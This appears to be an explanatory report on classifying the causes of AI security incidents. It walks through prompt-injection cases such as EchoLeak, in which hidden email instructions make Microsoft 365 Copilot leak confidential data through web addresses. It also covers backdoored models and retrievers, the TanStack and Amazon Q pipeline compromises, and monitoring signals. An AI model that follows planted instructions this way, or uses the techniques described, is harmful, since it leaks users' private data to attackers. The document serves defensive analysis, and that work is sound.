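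Prompt injection succeeds because language models do not reliably separate instructions from data. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which argues that this weakness may be permanent and compares prompt injection with SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands in a field meant for data, such as a surname. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart so that the database never runs the surname as a command.

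A language model has no boundary between instructions and data. It receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved text as one sequence of tokens, and predicts the next token. Developers can mark the untrusted text or train the model to prioritize the operator's instructions. David C argues that these methods make an attack harder but only add the idea of a boundary to a technology that has none. Blocking known phrases is even weaker, because an attacker can reword the instruction in endless ways.

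David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker can trick into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. He recommends limiting the harm with ordinary software controls. For example, a model processing a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger would. If an organization cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

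*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025), published a few months before the NCSC post, comes closest to an opposing view. It agrees that the risk is inherent in current models but says that prompt injection is "not necessarily a vulnerability". Microsoft reserves that word for cases with a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user did not intend. It designs its products on the assumption that some injections will succeed, and tries to block their impact.

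Microsoft and David C would both limit what a manipulated model can do, so they disagree more about what to call the fault than how to fix it. The disagreement still affects what an analyst records as the cause. An analyst who followed Microsoft's usage would record the missing barrier that let data out, and might omit the model's tendency to follow planted text. One who followed David C would record that tendency and the privileges that made it dangerous. The second record is more useful for comparing incidents, because barriers vary between products.

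### EchoLeak, a flaw with several causes

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails, chats and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could make it leak confidential data by sending an employee a single email. The employee did not need to open the email or click on anything. When the employee later asked a question, Copilot's search could add the email to the prompt alongside internal files. Hidden instructions in the email then made Copilot put confidential details in a web address in its answer, and the employee's software contacted that address automatically.

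*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses the attack from public information without reproducing it. The paper describes several safeguards that failed in sequence, so an analyst can apply the but-for test to each condition.

| Condition | The same attack without it |
|---|---|
| Copilot combined outside email with internal files | The instructions never reach a prompt that contains confidential files |
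| The model followed instructions in retrieved text | Copilot answers the question and leaks nothing |
| A classifier failed to recognize the email as an attack | Copilot blocks this email, though a reworded one might pass |
| A filter missed one way of writing links to outside sites | The attacker's address does not appear in the answer |
| The employee's software loaded images automatically | The leak happens only if the employee clicks a link |
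| An approved Microsoft service could contact outside addresses | The software blocks the image, and again the employee has to click |

EchoLeak is mainly an architecture vulnerability, because every condition contributed to the attack and none required a tampered component. The email was untrusted data, but its presence in the mailbox was not a provenance failure, because mailboxes are meant to receive messages from outsiders. Copilot could have used the sender's origin to decide which questions the email could help answer, a kind of control that Reddy and Gujral recommend, so one could reasonably argue that provenance was still involved. Even so, the fault would lie in how the system used information about origin, since nobody was mistaken about where the email came from.

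Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, but there is no public evidence that anyone exploited it. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports Microsoft's statement that its customers were unaffected. The public vulnerability record, reproduced by GCVE (2025), lists exploitation as "none". Aim Security's *EchoLeak* also reports that no customers were affected, but says Copilot's default settings had very likely left most organizations using it at risk. EchoLeak would count as an incident under Bieringer and colleagues' definition, which includes potential compromises, but probably not under one that requires an actual or imminent threat.

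Press coverage can obscure this distinction. In *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, Fadilpašić (2026) calls ReLeak, a set of three similar flaws, a "campaign" to steal data from victims. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the researchers who found the flaws know of no real attacks.

Microsoft repaired EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers did not have to act. Adir Gruss, Aim Security's co-founder, told Goldman that Microsoft tried to fix it in April 2025, found further problems in May, and finished the repair that month. Microsoft has published little detail. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now removes certain links and embedded images from outside content, and that Microsoft added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages in some contexts.

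These repairs close routes for data to leave and reduce the mixing of outside and internal material, but they do not give the model a reliable boundary between instructions and data. This suggests that Microsoft treated the open routes and the mixing as the causes it could remove, in line with its policy of blocking the impact. However, a repair shows what was practical to change, and the most important cause may be something else.

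Later flaws support that caution:

- In June 2026, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) announced that the company had fixed another flaw, known as SearchLeak. It combined prompt injection with ordinary web security faults, according to OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026).
- In August, Microsoft patched a flaw that let attackers extract data through a crafted web address, as OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) reports.
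- Between September and November, it patched the three ReLeak flaws, which again began with an unopened email. Data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code.

The same team found EchoLeak and ReLeak, and *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the team as saying that "too little progress has been made". *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw that predates EchoLeak, fixed in July 2024, in which a phishing email made the assistant gather inbox data and hide it in a link. The model's tendency to follow planted text remained across these flaws, even as the way data left the system changed.

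Experts describe the underlying cause differently. Gruss told Goldman that the basic design flaw is that agents process trusted and untrusted data together, and that either the models or the applications built on them could separate the two more clearly. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison blames a combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also describes EchoLeak as a combination, and lists the model's instruction-following as a separate part. Gruss's diagnosis explains why the problem keeps returning, but the combination is the better root cause to record because a deployer can remove one of its parts now.

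The official weakness label has also changed. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists EchoLeak as command injection (CWE-77). GCVE's newer copy lists it under CWE-74, a broader injection category. Both labels describe a failure to neutralize "special elements" in an input. If David C is right, ordinary sentences can carry an attack and there is no fixed set of elements to neutralize, so CWE-1427, the dedicated entry for prompt injection, would fit better.

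### A planted document: data or architecture?

Suppose an attacker adds a document to the insurer's retrieval store. This could be classified as a data failure, because the store is meant to supply trustworthy material and somebody let in a file without checking it. Deleting the file ends the attack, and checking new files would have prevented it. The incident could instead be classified as an architecture failure, because a document should not be able to control the system, whoever wrote it, and a store that includes customers' files or incoming email will always contain some hostile text.

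If a document in a chatbot's data store contains a false statement, such as an invented excess for flood claims, and the chatbot repeats it, the cause is a data provenance failure, because the system worked as designed with bad material. If the document contains an instruction and the model carries it out, the main cause is an architecture vulnerability. In that case, investigators should also record a provenance failure if the organization had promised to vet the store, or could reasonably have been expected to, and vetting would have caught the document.

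Investigators can test an unclear case by giving the model the same text through another route, such as a customer's question. If the attack still works, the store only delivered the instruction, a distinction Truong-Le and colleagues draw. If the attack works only from the store, the special trust the system gives stored text is itself a design fault, and both categories may apply.

The retriever, the model that selects documents to match a question, can also be at fault. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) reports experiments on retrievers with backdoors in their own weights. Retraining on 27,500 clean examples left a large gap between performance on normal questions and on questions containing the trigger. If harmful results continue after the planted document is removed, investigators should examine the retriever before blaming the remaining files.

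### A backdoor: data, weights or supplier?

Poisoned data is a strong candidate for the root cause of a backdoor, because a developer who keeps the dataset may train the same backdoor into the next model. But the fault is now in the weights, which is one reason to follow CoSAI in calling a backdoor a model incident. Responders must replace or repair the model whatever they discover about its data. Naming the supplier as the cause is most practical for an organization that downloaded the finished model, since it could neither inspect the training data nor control the training.

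A cause record should follow the route by which the backdoor entered the organization that is keeping the record:

- If the organization trained the model on poisoned data that it had collected without adequate checks, the cause is a data provenance failure.
- If someone altered the weights inside its own training or release process, the cause is a pipeline integrity failure.
- If the backdoor was already in a model from another organization, the cause is a supply-chain compromise.

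The same backdoor can have two correct classifications, because each organization records a cause that it can change. A supplier that trained a model on poisoned web text would record a data provenance failure, while an insurer that downloaded the model would record a supply-chain compromise. If it is unclear how the backdoor got into the model, investigators should write "unknown" until laboratory tests on the data and weights can identify the route.

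A backdoor fails the test for an architecture vulnerability because it would not exist if the data and weights were clean. The results on poisoning give some support to the opposing argument, that every backdoor is an architecture vulnerability because a well-designed model would not learn a dangerous rule from a tiny share of its data. If the design let the backdoor do unnecessary harm, for instance by allowing an agent to run commands without approval, it belongs in the record as a further cause.

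### A known weakness that nobody can fix

Prompt injection also raises the question of whether an unfixable weakness counts as a cause. The argument for counting it is that EchoLeak would have failed without the model's tendency to follow planted text, so the weakness passes the but-for test. Leaving it out would also hide what the Copilot flaws have in common and make it harder to identify the affected systems if researchers found a solution.

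The argument against blaming the model is that people have known about the weakness since at least 2022, when the term "prompt injection" appeared. David C describes it as a residual risk that organizations must manage, and Microsoft advises developers to assume that indirect prompt injection is inevitable. On this view, the blame belongs with the deployer's choice to connect the model to private data, because that choice is what the deployer can change.

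Each argument is right about part of the record. The record should list the weakness as a contributing cause and note that it has no complete fix. The root cause should be the nearest condition that someone could have changed while the system was in use, such as excessive access or an open route for data to leave. In the insurer's case, the root cause is the tool that would fetch any customer's file.

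Investigators should also find out whether anyone knowingly accepted the risk. If the insurer had assessed prompt injection, restricted the tool and agreed to tolerate small leaks, a leak within those limits would be an accepted risk that materialized. The insurer might then reconsider the limits without recording a new design fault. If nobody had made such a decision, the risk would not have been accepted, and the lack of an assessment might be a process failure. Entries for accepted risks need a date, because a weakness that can't be fixed today may be fixable next year, and an organization that ignored the fix could no longer claim it had to accept the weakness.

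## Telling pipeline failures from supply-chain compromises

Pipeline failures involve tampering with an organization's own process, while supply-chain compromises involve tampering with a component from outside. One attack can be both, because one organization's release is often another's component.

### How code and models reach users

The insurer's engineers keep the chatbot's code in a source repository, which stores every version of each file. An engineer proposes a change by opening a pull request, and on an open-source project a stranger can do the same. After a review, someone merges the change into the main version. An automated build service then fetches the code, downloads the libraries it needs, runs tests and packages the result. It often caches the libraries to save time on the next build.

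The build service holds access tokens, which are credentials for other services. One token might let it read the repository, and another might let it publish the package. The service may also sign the package, which ties the file's hash to an identity, so anyone can check whether the file has changed since it was signed. Finished code goes to a package registry, such as npm for JavaScript, and model weights often go to a model hub, such as Hugging Face.

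| Point of entry | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|
| Source repository | Malicious code enters later releases and looks like an ordinary change |
| Automated build | The attacker can alter the package without touching the repository, and may be able to read the build's credentials |
| Access token | The attacker can do whatever the token permits, such as commit code or publish a package |
| Signing key | A fake file passes as the publisher's own |
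| Package registry or model hub | A malicious file reaches everyone who downloads that version |

*Threats & mitigations*, part of the SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework for securing how software is built, describes many ways an attacker can compromise software. For example, an attacker can submit a harmful change together with a second change that reverses it, so a reviewer who looks only at the combined result won't see the harmful change. An attacker can also use one build to replace a tool that the next build on the same machine will use.

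### Who controlled the component?

To choose between the categories, investigators can ask who controlled the component when someone altered it. The cause is a pipeline integrity failure if the organization keeping the record controlled it, and a supply-chain compromise if another organization did.

Suppose an insurer finds an altered model file on its server. If the attacker changed the file on the model hub before the insurer's engineers downloaded it, the insurer should record a supply-chain compromise. If the attacker changed the file after the download, the insurer should record a pipeline integrity failure, even though another company trained the model.

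An organization controls a component if it decides who may change it, even if someone else owns the computer that holds it. The insurer's repository may be on GitHub's servers, but the insurer decides who can write to it, so an attacker who steals an engineer's password has broken into the insurer's own pipeline. SLSA gives the example of an employee at a hosting service who uses an internal tool to push changes into a customer's repository. The customer's settings could not have stopped that, so the customer would record a supply-chain compromise.

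The rule applies only if somebody made a component malicious. An unintended weakness in a supplier's genuine product is an architecture vulnerability, even if only the supplier can repair it. A supplier that deliberately ships harmful code causes a supply-chain compromise, which SLSA's controls, by its own account, cannot directly prevent.

### TanStack's pipeline

TanStack publishes open-source JavaScript libraries. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 of its npm packages within about six minutes. TanStack's *Postmortem*, dated the same day, gives this sequence:

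1. The attacker copied TanStack's repository, added malicious code to the copy and opened a pull request.
2. An automated job that measured package sizes ran the stranger's code without waiting for anyone's approval.
3. The code put altered files into the repository's build cache, under the name that the release job would later look up. The attacker then emptied the pull request and closed it.
4. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix. This started the release job, which loaded the altered cache and ran the attacker's code.
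5. The code read a publishing token from the build machine's memory and sent malicious packages straight to npm. Tests had failed, so the release job skipped its own publishing step.

TanStack identifies three weaknesses: the job that ran strangers' code, the cache that this job shared with the release job, and the token that code on the build machine could read. It considers each one necessary and none sufficient, so all three pass the but-for test. TanStack's account is provisional and ends with ten open questions, including whether the size-measuring job called the caching tool. Later analyses repeat the same sequence of events but draw on TanStack's account, so they do little to settle that question.

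TanStack's title calls the event a "supply-chain compromise", and InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) uses a similar label. That is what TanStack's users experienced, but TanStack's own record should classify it as a pipeline integrity failure, because TanStack controlled the cache and the release job. The post-mortem says that the publishing workflow "was not compromised". OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), a copy of the official security advisory, says more precisely that the workflow "was not modified". Nobody edited the workflow's instructions, but the attacker changed the material it worked with, which is still an unauthorized change to the process.

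GitHub supplied the build service, but nobody had tampered with it, so under the control rule this is still a failure of TanStack's pipeline. The service's shared cache is a known design issue and belongs in the record as a contributing architecture vulnerability. GitHub can fix it for everyone, while TanStack could protect itself by not running strangers' code where it could reach the cache.

### What a valid signature proves

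The malicious packages carried valid provenance attestations, which are signed statements of where and how a build service made a package. The attestations listed the correct repository, workflow and branch, and were indistinguishable from those on legitimate packages. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), named after the wider attack campaign, explains that an attestation records what the build service observed. The service could not detect that TanStack never meant the attacker's code to run.

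Even a user who accepted only packages from TanStack's official pipeline would have accepted these. Attestations are more useful against impostors, because someone who uploads a lookalike package from another repository can't produce an attestation from TanStack's repository.

SLSA grades build services by level. At Build Level 2, a hosted service builds the package and authenticates the record of its origin. Level 3 adds isolation, so that one build cannot alter another's cache or reach the signing credentials. Several reports described the malicious packages as Level 3, but the SLSA project points out that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. It argues that a Level 3 service would have blocked the cache poisoning. The project has an interest in defending its framework, though the isolation rules it cites directly cover this attack. It also acknowledges that Level 3 would not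 have corrected the job setting that let the attacker in, and that isolation cannot show whether the source code is malicious.

Model signing works in a similar way. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes three kinds of claim that a signature can protect. An integrity claim gives a model's hash, a provenance claim gives the process and inputs that produced it, and a property claim gives a fact such as a test score. Each is true only "as attested by identity A", so users must first decide whether they trust A. When CoSAI wrote this in September 2025, the open-source signing tool it recommended could sign model files, but signed provenance was planned for later releases. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* also describes trusted provenance for training as a future step. Investigators may therefore learn less from a valid model signature than they did from TanStack's attestations.

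Signatures can show when tampering happened. CoSAI recommends signing a model when training ends and again when the producer publishes it. If the two signed hashes differ and no authorized step explains the change, someone altered the model inside the producer's process. If the user's copy doesn't match the published signature, the change came later, at the hub, in transit or on the user's own machines. Only a change on the user's own machines would be the user's pipeline failure.

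Tampering before or during signing needs another test. An independent party can rebuild the package from the same source and compare the results, as SLSA suggests. TanStack's main source code was clean, so an untampered rebuild would not have matched the malicious packages. The comparison works only if the build normally produces identical output each time. This test is much harder to apply to a model, because a second training run is expensive and rarely produces exactly the same weights.

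### The same attack at OpenAI

Installing an affected package ran a program that collected passwords, tokens and keys from the user's computer. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published two days after the attack, reports that the malware reached two employees' devices. The attackers then got into some of the internal code repositories those employees could access and took limited credential material.

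Those repositories held the signing certificates for OpenAI's apps on Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. With such a certificate, an attacker could try to pass off a fake app as OpenAI's. The company began replacing the certificates, worked with platform providers to block their misuse, and gave macOS users until 12 June to update.

OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, compromised its production systems or intellectual property, or altered its software. It also saw no misuse of the stolen credentials. It had hired an outside forensics firm, which makes these findings somewhat more credible. But they do not prove that nothing happened, and outsiders cannot see any evidence a supplier withholds.

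OpenAI's record should list the cause as a supply-chain compromise, because TanStack controlled the packages when the attacker altered them. OpenAI was gradually introducing settings that include a minimum age for new package versions, but the two devices did not have them yet. OpenAI says the settings would have prevented the download, so their absence is a contributing cause that was OpenAI's to fix.

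The disclosure does not describe an attack on an AI system as such, so under a strict definition OpenAI's case may be an ordinary security incident at an AI company. The control rule works the same way in either case. The attack also reached Grafana Labs on 11 May, according to the company's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*. Outside investigators from the security firm Mandiant found no evidence of tampering in the production code Grafana Labs delivers to users. Grafana Labs would also record a supply-chain compromise, although the consequences differed from OpenAI's.

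Customers further down the supply chain need to run their own investigations. Sharma argues in *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence* that a supplier can describe what happened in its own environment, but the organization using the AI system still has to document what happened in its own. If the insurer used OpenAI's models, it could not learn from OpenAI's reassurance whether its own engineers had installed a malicious TanStack package.

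### Amazon Q Developer, a failure inside one company

In July 2025, an attacker got malicious code into an official release of the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces this to an access token with excessive permissions in the extension's build configuration. The attacker used the token to commit the code to the repository, and version 1.84.0 automatically included it.

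According to a companion bulletin, AWS (2025), the attacker got the token through AWS's build service, CodeBuild, which could automatically run code from a stranger's pull request. That code could read the repository token from the build machine's memory. The attack resembles TanStack's, but here the malicious code entered the source repository itself. An independent rebuild would have reproduced that code, so investigators would have had to check the commit history as well.

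The attack failed because of a syntax error. AWS says the code did not execute, while *CodeBreach*, by the security company Wiz, reports that it ran on users' machines before failing. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025) reconciles the two accounts by reporting that the code ran when the extension started but could not complete its call to Amazon Q's command-line tool. The syntax error limited the harm but does not change the cause, because the attacker's code had already passed through the whole release process.

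The stated cause also changed within two days. The first version of AWS's bulletin, dated 23 July, described an attempted code modification and did not mention the token's permissions. An analyst filling in a record that day should have listed the cause as "unknown".

For AWS this is a pipeline integrity failure, and for anyone who installed version 1.84.0 it is a supply-chain compromise. The token's permissions are a reasonable root cause, because the attacker could not have committed code with a read-only token, however they obtained it. Later events suggest a broader cause, since correcting that one token left other projects exposed to a similar attack. In January 2026, AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) disclosed that Wiz's researchers had gained the ability to commit code to an AWS repository, because a filter meant to let only trusted accounts start builds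 also accepted others. AWS then added more protection for builds that hold credentials in memory.

AWS also sells CodeBuild to other organizations. If an attacker used the same memory weakness against an outside customer, the customer would still record a pipeline integrity failure, because the attacker altered the customer's own repository. CodeBuild's weakness would be a contributing architecture vulnerability. The customer could restrict its token, but only AWS could add protection to CodeBuild.

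### Weights, datasets, adapters and tool servers

AI systems have components that ordinary software lacks, such as checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) warns that a malicious insider could alter a checkpoint and then force training to restart from it. This is a pipeline integrity failure for the organization doing the training. Loading a model in Python's pickle format can also run code hidden in the file, so an attacker can use such a file to attack a server without changing any of the model's answers.

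Datasets are harder to classify, partly because some contain web addresses instead of the material itself. The owner of a website can change a page after the dataset's publisher looked at it. A data provenance failure fits best if nobody checked that the page was still the same, because neither the publisher nor the user has lost control of anything. If an attacker altered the files while a vendor held them, the user should record a supply-chain compromise, and add a provenance failure if the user skipped a check that would have caught the change.

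An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a larger model behaves. The insurer might train its own adapter for a downloaded model. If the chatbot misbehaves, the engineers can run the model without the adapter. If the fault disappears, they should ask who controlled the adapter when it went wrong, though the fault may occur only when the adapter and model are combined. If the insurer passes the combined model to a subsidiary, the insurer becomes a producer as well as a user, a change of role that CoSAI also describes.

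A tool server is a program that offers tools to a model, often from another organization's computers. The server's operator can change what a tool does at any time, and the user has no file whose hash would reveal the change. The user records an incident as a supply-chain compromise if an attacker alters a tool on an outside server, and as a pipeline integrity failure if the attacker changes the user's own list of approved servers.

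AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw that could let commands in a project's configuration files run automatically when someone opened a malicious project in Amazon Q's plugins and chose to trust it. Nobody had altered the plugins, so the flaw is an architecture vulnerability.

### What a bill of materials can establish

A software bill of materials is a list of a product's components and their versions. For AI systems, CoSAI recommends a much longer record that covers the sources, versions and checksums of training data, how developers processed the data, and any pretrained models they started from. For the finished application, it would also cover filters, retrieval components, tools, plugins and the libraries each of these depends on.

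After an attack, such a list lets responders find affected systems quickly. When TanStack named the 84 versions, a company with good records could search for them instead of asking every team. The list also identifies the supplier, which helps investigators apply the control rule.

A component's presence on a bill of materials does not mean that it is safe. An accurate bill of materials made a minute after the attack would have shown a TanStack package with a plausible version number. A bill of materials also can't establish its own accuracy. SLSA compares it to an ingredient label and recommends provenance to show that nobody has tampered with the label. The TanStack attack showed that a compromised package can have both an accurate bill of materials and valid provenance.

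How someone compiles the list also matters. Each malicious TanStack package fetched a second component, which ran the attacker's program and then, by design, failed to install. According to OSV, npm then discarded the component, leaving no trace of it in the folder of installed packages. A list compiled from that folder would have included the TanStack package but missed the component that launched the attack. A list of what a company ships to customers may also leave out tools that only its developers install, which could hide an infection like the one at OpenAI.

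### A supplier's supplier

The TanStack attacker used a worm, a self-spreading program that looked for other packages each victim maintained and republished them with the same malicious code. SLSA reports that it spread to more than 170 packages, including some under the names of the AI company Mistral and the software company UiPath. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a series of large attacks on open-source software in 2025 and the first half of 2026, so investigators should expect to trace causes through several organizations.

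Suppose the worm had infected a company that makes a document reader, and the insurer had installed the reader in its chatbot.

| Whose record | What the attacker altered | Category |
|---|---|---|
| TanStack | Its own build cache | Pipeline integrity failure |
| The document-reader company | A TanStack package it installed, then its own releases | Supply-chain compromise, followed by a pipeline integrity failure |
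| The insurer | The document reader it installed | Supply-chain compromise |

The insurer's category is the same no matter how many organizations the attack passed through. SLSA makes the related point that each dependency has its own full set of threats, as do its own dependencies. The insurer's record should name the component that brought in the harm and, in a separate field, the earliest known point of alteration.

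Both entries are useful because they lead to different repairs. The insurer can question or replace its supplier, the document-reader company, or hold it to its contract. The insurer can use the origin to search for other products that may contain the same TanStack package. The same applies to widely shared AI libraries such as LiteLLM, which attackers compromised twice in 2026. If the supplier cannot explain how the malicious code got in, the insurer can still record a supply-chain compromise and enter "unknown" for the origin.

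## When human error or missed detection counts as a cause

In many security incidents, somebody made a mistake and nobody noticed the attack in time. The insurer's manager suspended file inspections, and no alarm sounded when the chatbot printed forty strangers' addresses. Safety researchers dispute whether human error is a cause at all. A lack of monitoring causes some incidents, but only prolongs others or makes them harder to explain.

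### The case against stopping at human error

*Human error* (Reason, 2000) describes two ways of explaining an accident. In the person approach, investigators look for the individual who was careless or forgetful, which leads to retraining, discipline or another written procedure. In the system approach, they assume that people will make errors even in the best organizations, and ask why the defences failed. Reason favours the system approach, in which errors are seen as "consequences rather than causes".

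James Reason distinguishes active failures from latent conditions. An active failure is an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the system, such as a slip or a broken rule. A latent condition is a weakness left by earlier decisions of designers, managers or the people who write procedures, such as understaffing or an alarm that nobody trusts, and it can lie dormant for years. He says nearly all accidents involve both, but an organization can find and fix latent conditions in advance, while specific active failures are hard to foresee.

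The same circumstances also tend to lead to the same errors, whoever is involved. In 1947 Paul Fitts examined 460 cases of "pilot error" and found that a large share involved pilots confusing the flap and landing gear handles, according to O'Reilly's *The New View of Human Error*, an extract from a handbook by the safety researcher Sidney Dekker. The handles usually looked and felt alike and sat close together, so new pilots would have faced the same source of confusion.

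In *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?*, Dekker applies this reasoning to the crash of ValuJet Flight 592, which killed 110 people after oxygen generators caught fire in the hold. Prosecutors charged employees of a maintenance contractor who had loaded the generators without safety caps. Dekker points out that the work card required caps on generators that were not "expended", while the mechanics were removing ones that had "expired", a different property with a confusingly similar name. Caps were also unavailable in Miami.

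Dekker concludes that "we construct cause", because the investigator decides where to stop looking. He also objects to sorting errors into categories. Investigators who use labels such as "complacency" and "non-compliance" judge people without explaining what they did, and can mistake the label for an analysis.

This objection applies to the working category "human or process failure". An analyst who records only that category for the insurer's manager has assigned blame without identifying anything that can be fixed. The category is useful only if the record also describes the condition that led to the mistake.

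### What a purely system-based account leaves out

Wachter (2012), in *Personal accountability in healthcare*, accepts that most medical errors come from good people trying their best, but argues that some do not. In one case he describes, a neurologist twice refused to accept the transfer of a man with a head injury. When another hospital doctor called at night because the patient was getting worse, the neurologist put off seeing him until morning, and by then the patient had died. The first hospital had no brain scanner, and better systems might have helped, but an account that listed only the equipment and the transfer rules would omit the neurologist's failure to come when called.

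Reason held a similar view. In an earlier book, quoted by Wachter, he calls a no-blame culture "neither feasible nor desirable" and says that a small proportion of unsafe acts deserve sanctions. Wachter also describes a model by David Marx, an engineer and attorney, that separates three kinds of behaviour. Human error is inadvertent, at-risk behaviour is a shortcut that the person does not see as risky, and reckless behaviour is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Only reckless behaviour is blameworthy in this model.

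In *Balancing "no blame" with accountability in patient safety*, Wachter and Pronovost (2009) use hand washing as their example and suggest penalties for clinicians who repeatedly neglect it. They would first require strong evidence that the rule prevents harm, training for those who must follow it, changes that make it easy to follow, and a fair system for checking compliance. An organization that skipped the training could not treat the resulting errors as negligence.

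Some security incidents result from deliberate acts, such as an employee selling a copy of a model's weights, rather than from mistakes caused by poor equipment. CSET's *Key Takeaways From "The Mechanisms of AI Harm"* lists intentional mechanisms, such as misuse and cyberattacks, separately from unintentional ones, such as failures by people who work with an AI system, and argues that different mechanisms need different responses.

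Dekker regards punishment and learning as mutually exclusive, because frightened people stop reporting problems. This is too strong if an organization punishes only people who knowingly break workable rules and has told everyone what it will punish. His warning still matters in most cases, because Reason cites a finding from aviation maintenance that about 90 per cent of quality lapses were blameless. An investigator who starts by looking for a culprit will therefore usually be wrong.

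A human error is a contributing cause if the incident would not have happened without it. The record should include the error and note whether the person knowingly broke a rule. The root cause is usually the condition that would lead the next person to do the same thing. If an insider attacked the system, the insider's act is the attack technique, and the root cause is the access or missing check that let one person carry it out. Dismissing the insider would leave that weakness for someone else to exploit. Disciplinary decisions belong in a separate process.

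### Questions that lead to a repair

Dekker, Siegenthaler and Laursen (2007) recommend asking why an action made sense to the person at the time. The other questions below draw on the conditions that Reason says provoke errors and on the tests that Wachter describes.

| Question | What the answer may reveal | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| What was the person trying to achieve, and what did they know? | A goal that conflicted with security, or missing information | Change the target, or supply the information |
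| Would a colleague with similar training have done the same? | If so, a condition that affects everyone in the role | Repair the condition before considering discipline |
| Had anyone taught them the rule and the reason for it? | Missing training | Train everyone in the role |
| Did they have the time, staff and tools to follow the rule? | An unworkable procedure | Add staff, automate the check or rewrite the rule |
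| Did a warning appear, and did people normally trust it? | A missing alarm, or one with too many false alerts | Add or recalibrate the alarm |
| Could one person take the action alone? | A missing second check | Require approval that the software enforces |
| Did they knowingly break a workable rule, and had they done so before? | Recklessness, and earlier breaches that nobody acted on | Start a personnel process and audit the rule |

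If the insurer's manager believed that clerks inspected files only to check that the scans were legible, a colleague facing the same growing backlog would probably have suspended the inspections too. The insurer should then explain the inspections' security purpose in the procedure and require the security team's approval for any suspension.

If the security team had refused permission and the manager had gone ahead anyway, the record should include both facts. The insurer would still need software to enforce the same approval step, because a manager should not be able to switch off a security check alone.

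### Three roles of detection

Missing monitoring is a contributing cause of an incident if it would have prevented the harm. For example, the insurer could have used software that checked each answer before the customer saw it and held back any that contained another person's address. If that software would have caught this answer, its absence is a contributing cause of the leak.

Other monitoring would only have shortened the attack. An employee who reviewed the previous day's conversations each morning would have found the leak too late to protect the forty addresses, but could have stopped the attacker from repeating it. The lack of such a review did not cause the first leak, but it is a contributing cause of any later ones because it made the incident worse.

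Missing logs may hide the cause of an incident without contributing to it. Suppose an insurer's chatbot leaks addresses because of a PDF in its document store. If the insurer kept no record of which documents the chatbot retrieved, the same addresses would leak at the same time, but investigators might never trace them to the PDF. The after-action report should then list the missing log as a defect to repair, and it may have to list the cause as "unknown". If the PDF stays in the store because nobody could identify it, the missing log could become a contributing cause of the next incident. An automated monitor may also depend on the log, in which case its absence could affect detection as well as investigation.

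The effect of slow detection is easiest to calculate when an attack does harm at a steady rate. Suppose a corrupted entry in the retrieval store gives the wrong excess for flood claims and affects 200 answers a day:

- If the insurer finds and removes it after 2 days, it has affected 2 × 200 = 400 answers.
- If the insurer takes 30 days, it has affected 30 × 200 = 6,000 answers, or fifteen times as many.

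The unchecked entry caused all 6,000 wrong answers, in the sense that none would have occurred without it. The detection gap accounts for 5,600 of them only if the insurer could realistically have found the entry in 2 days. If good monitoring would have taken 10 days, the gap accounts for 4,000. Investigators therefore need to justify the detection time they use for comparison.

They should also separate the time taken to find the entry from the time taken to remove it. If staff noticed it after 2 days but didn't remove it until day 5, it would affect 1,000 answers, 600 of them because of the delay in removing it. When an attack does all its damage at once, as in the leak of the forty addresses, faster discovery may prevent very little of the harm.

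### Why ordinary monitoring misses these attacks

Security teams usually watch for malicious software, stolen passwords and unusual network connections. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attack on an AI system may involve none of these. If an attacker manipulates a chatbot into revealing another user's data, the request looks ordinary and the response has code 200, which web servers use for success.

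The insurer's attacker was a real customer who uploaded a permitted type of file and asked about flood cover. Only the meaning of the hidden text was malicious, and network monitoring does not examine meaning. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend supplementing filters for known attack phrases with software that classifies the intent of inputs and outputs, and with monitoring for unusual behaviour.

Signals that might reveal an attack include:

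- a single question that leads to many record lookups, or to tool calls in an unusual order
- answers that list one customer's record after another
- a burst of refusals followed by a successful request, which may mean that someone kept rewording a forbidden question until it worked
- far more document searches than usual for that user
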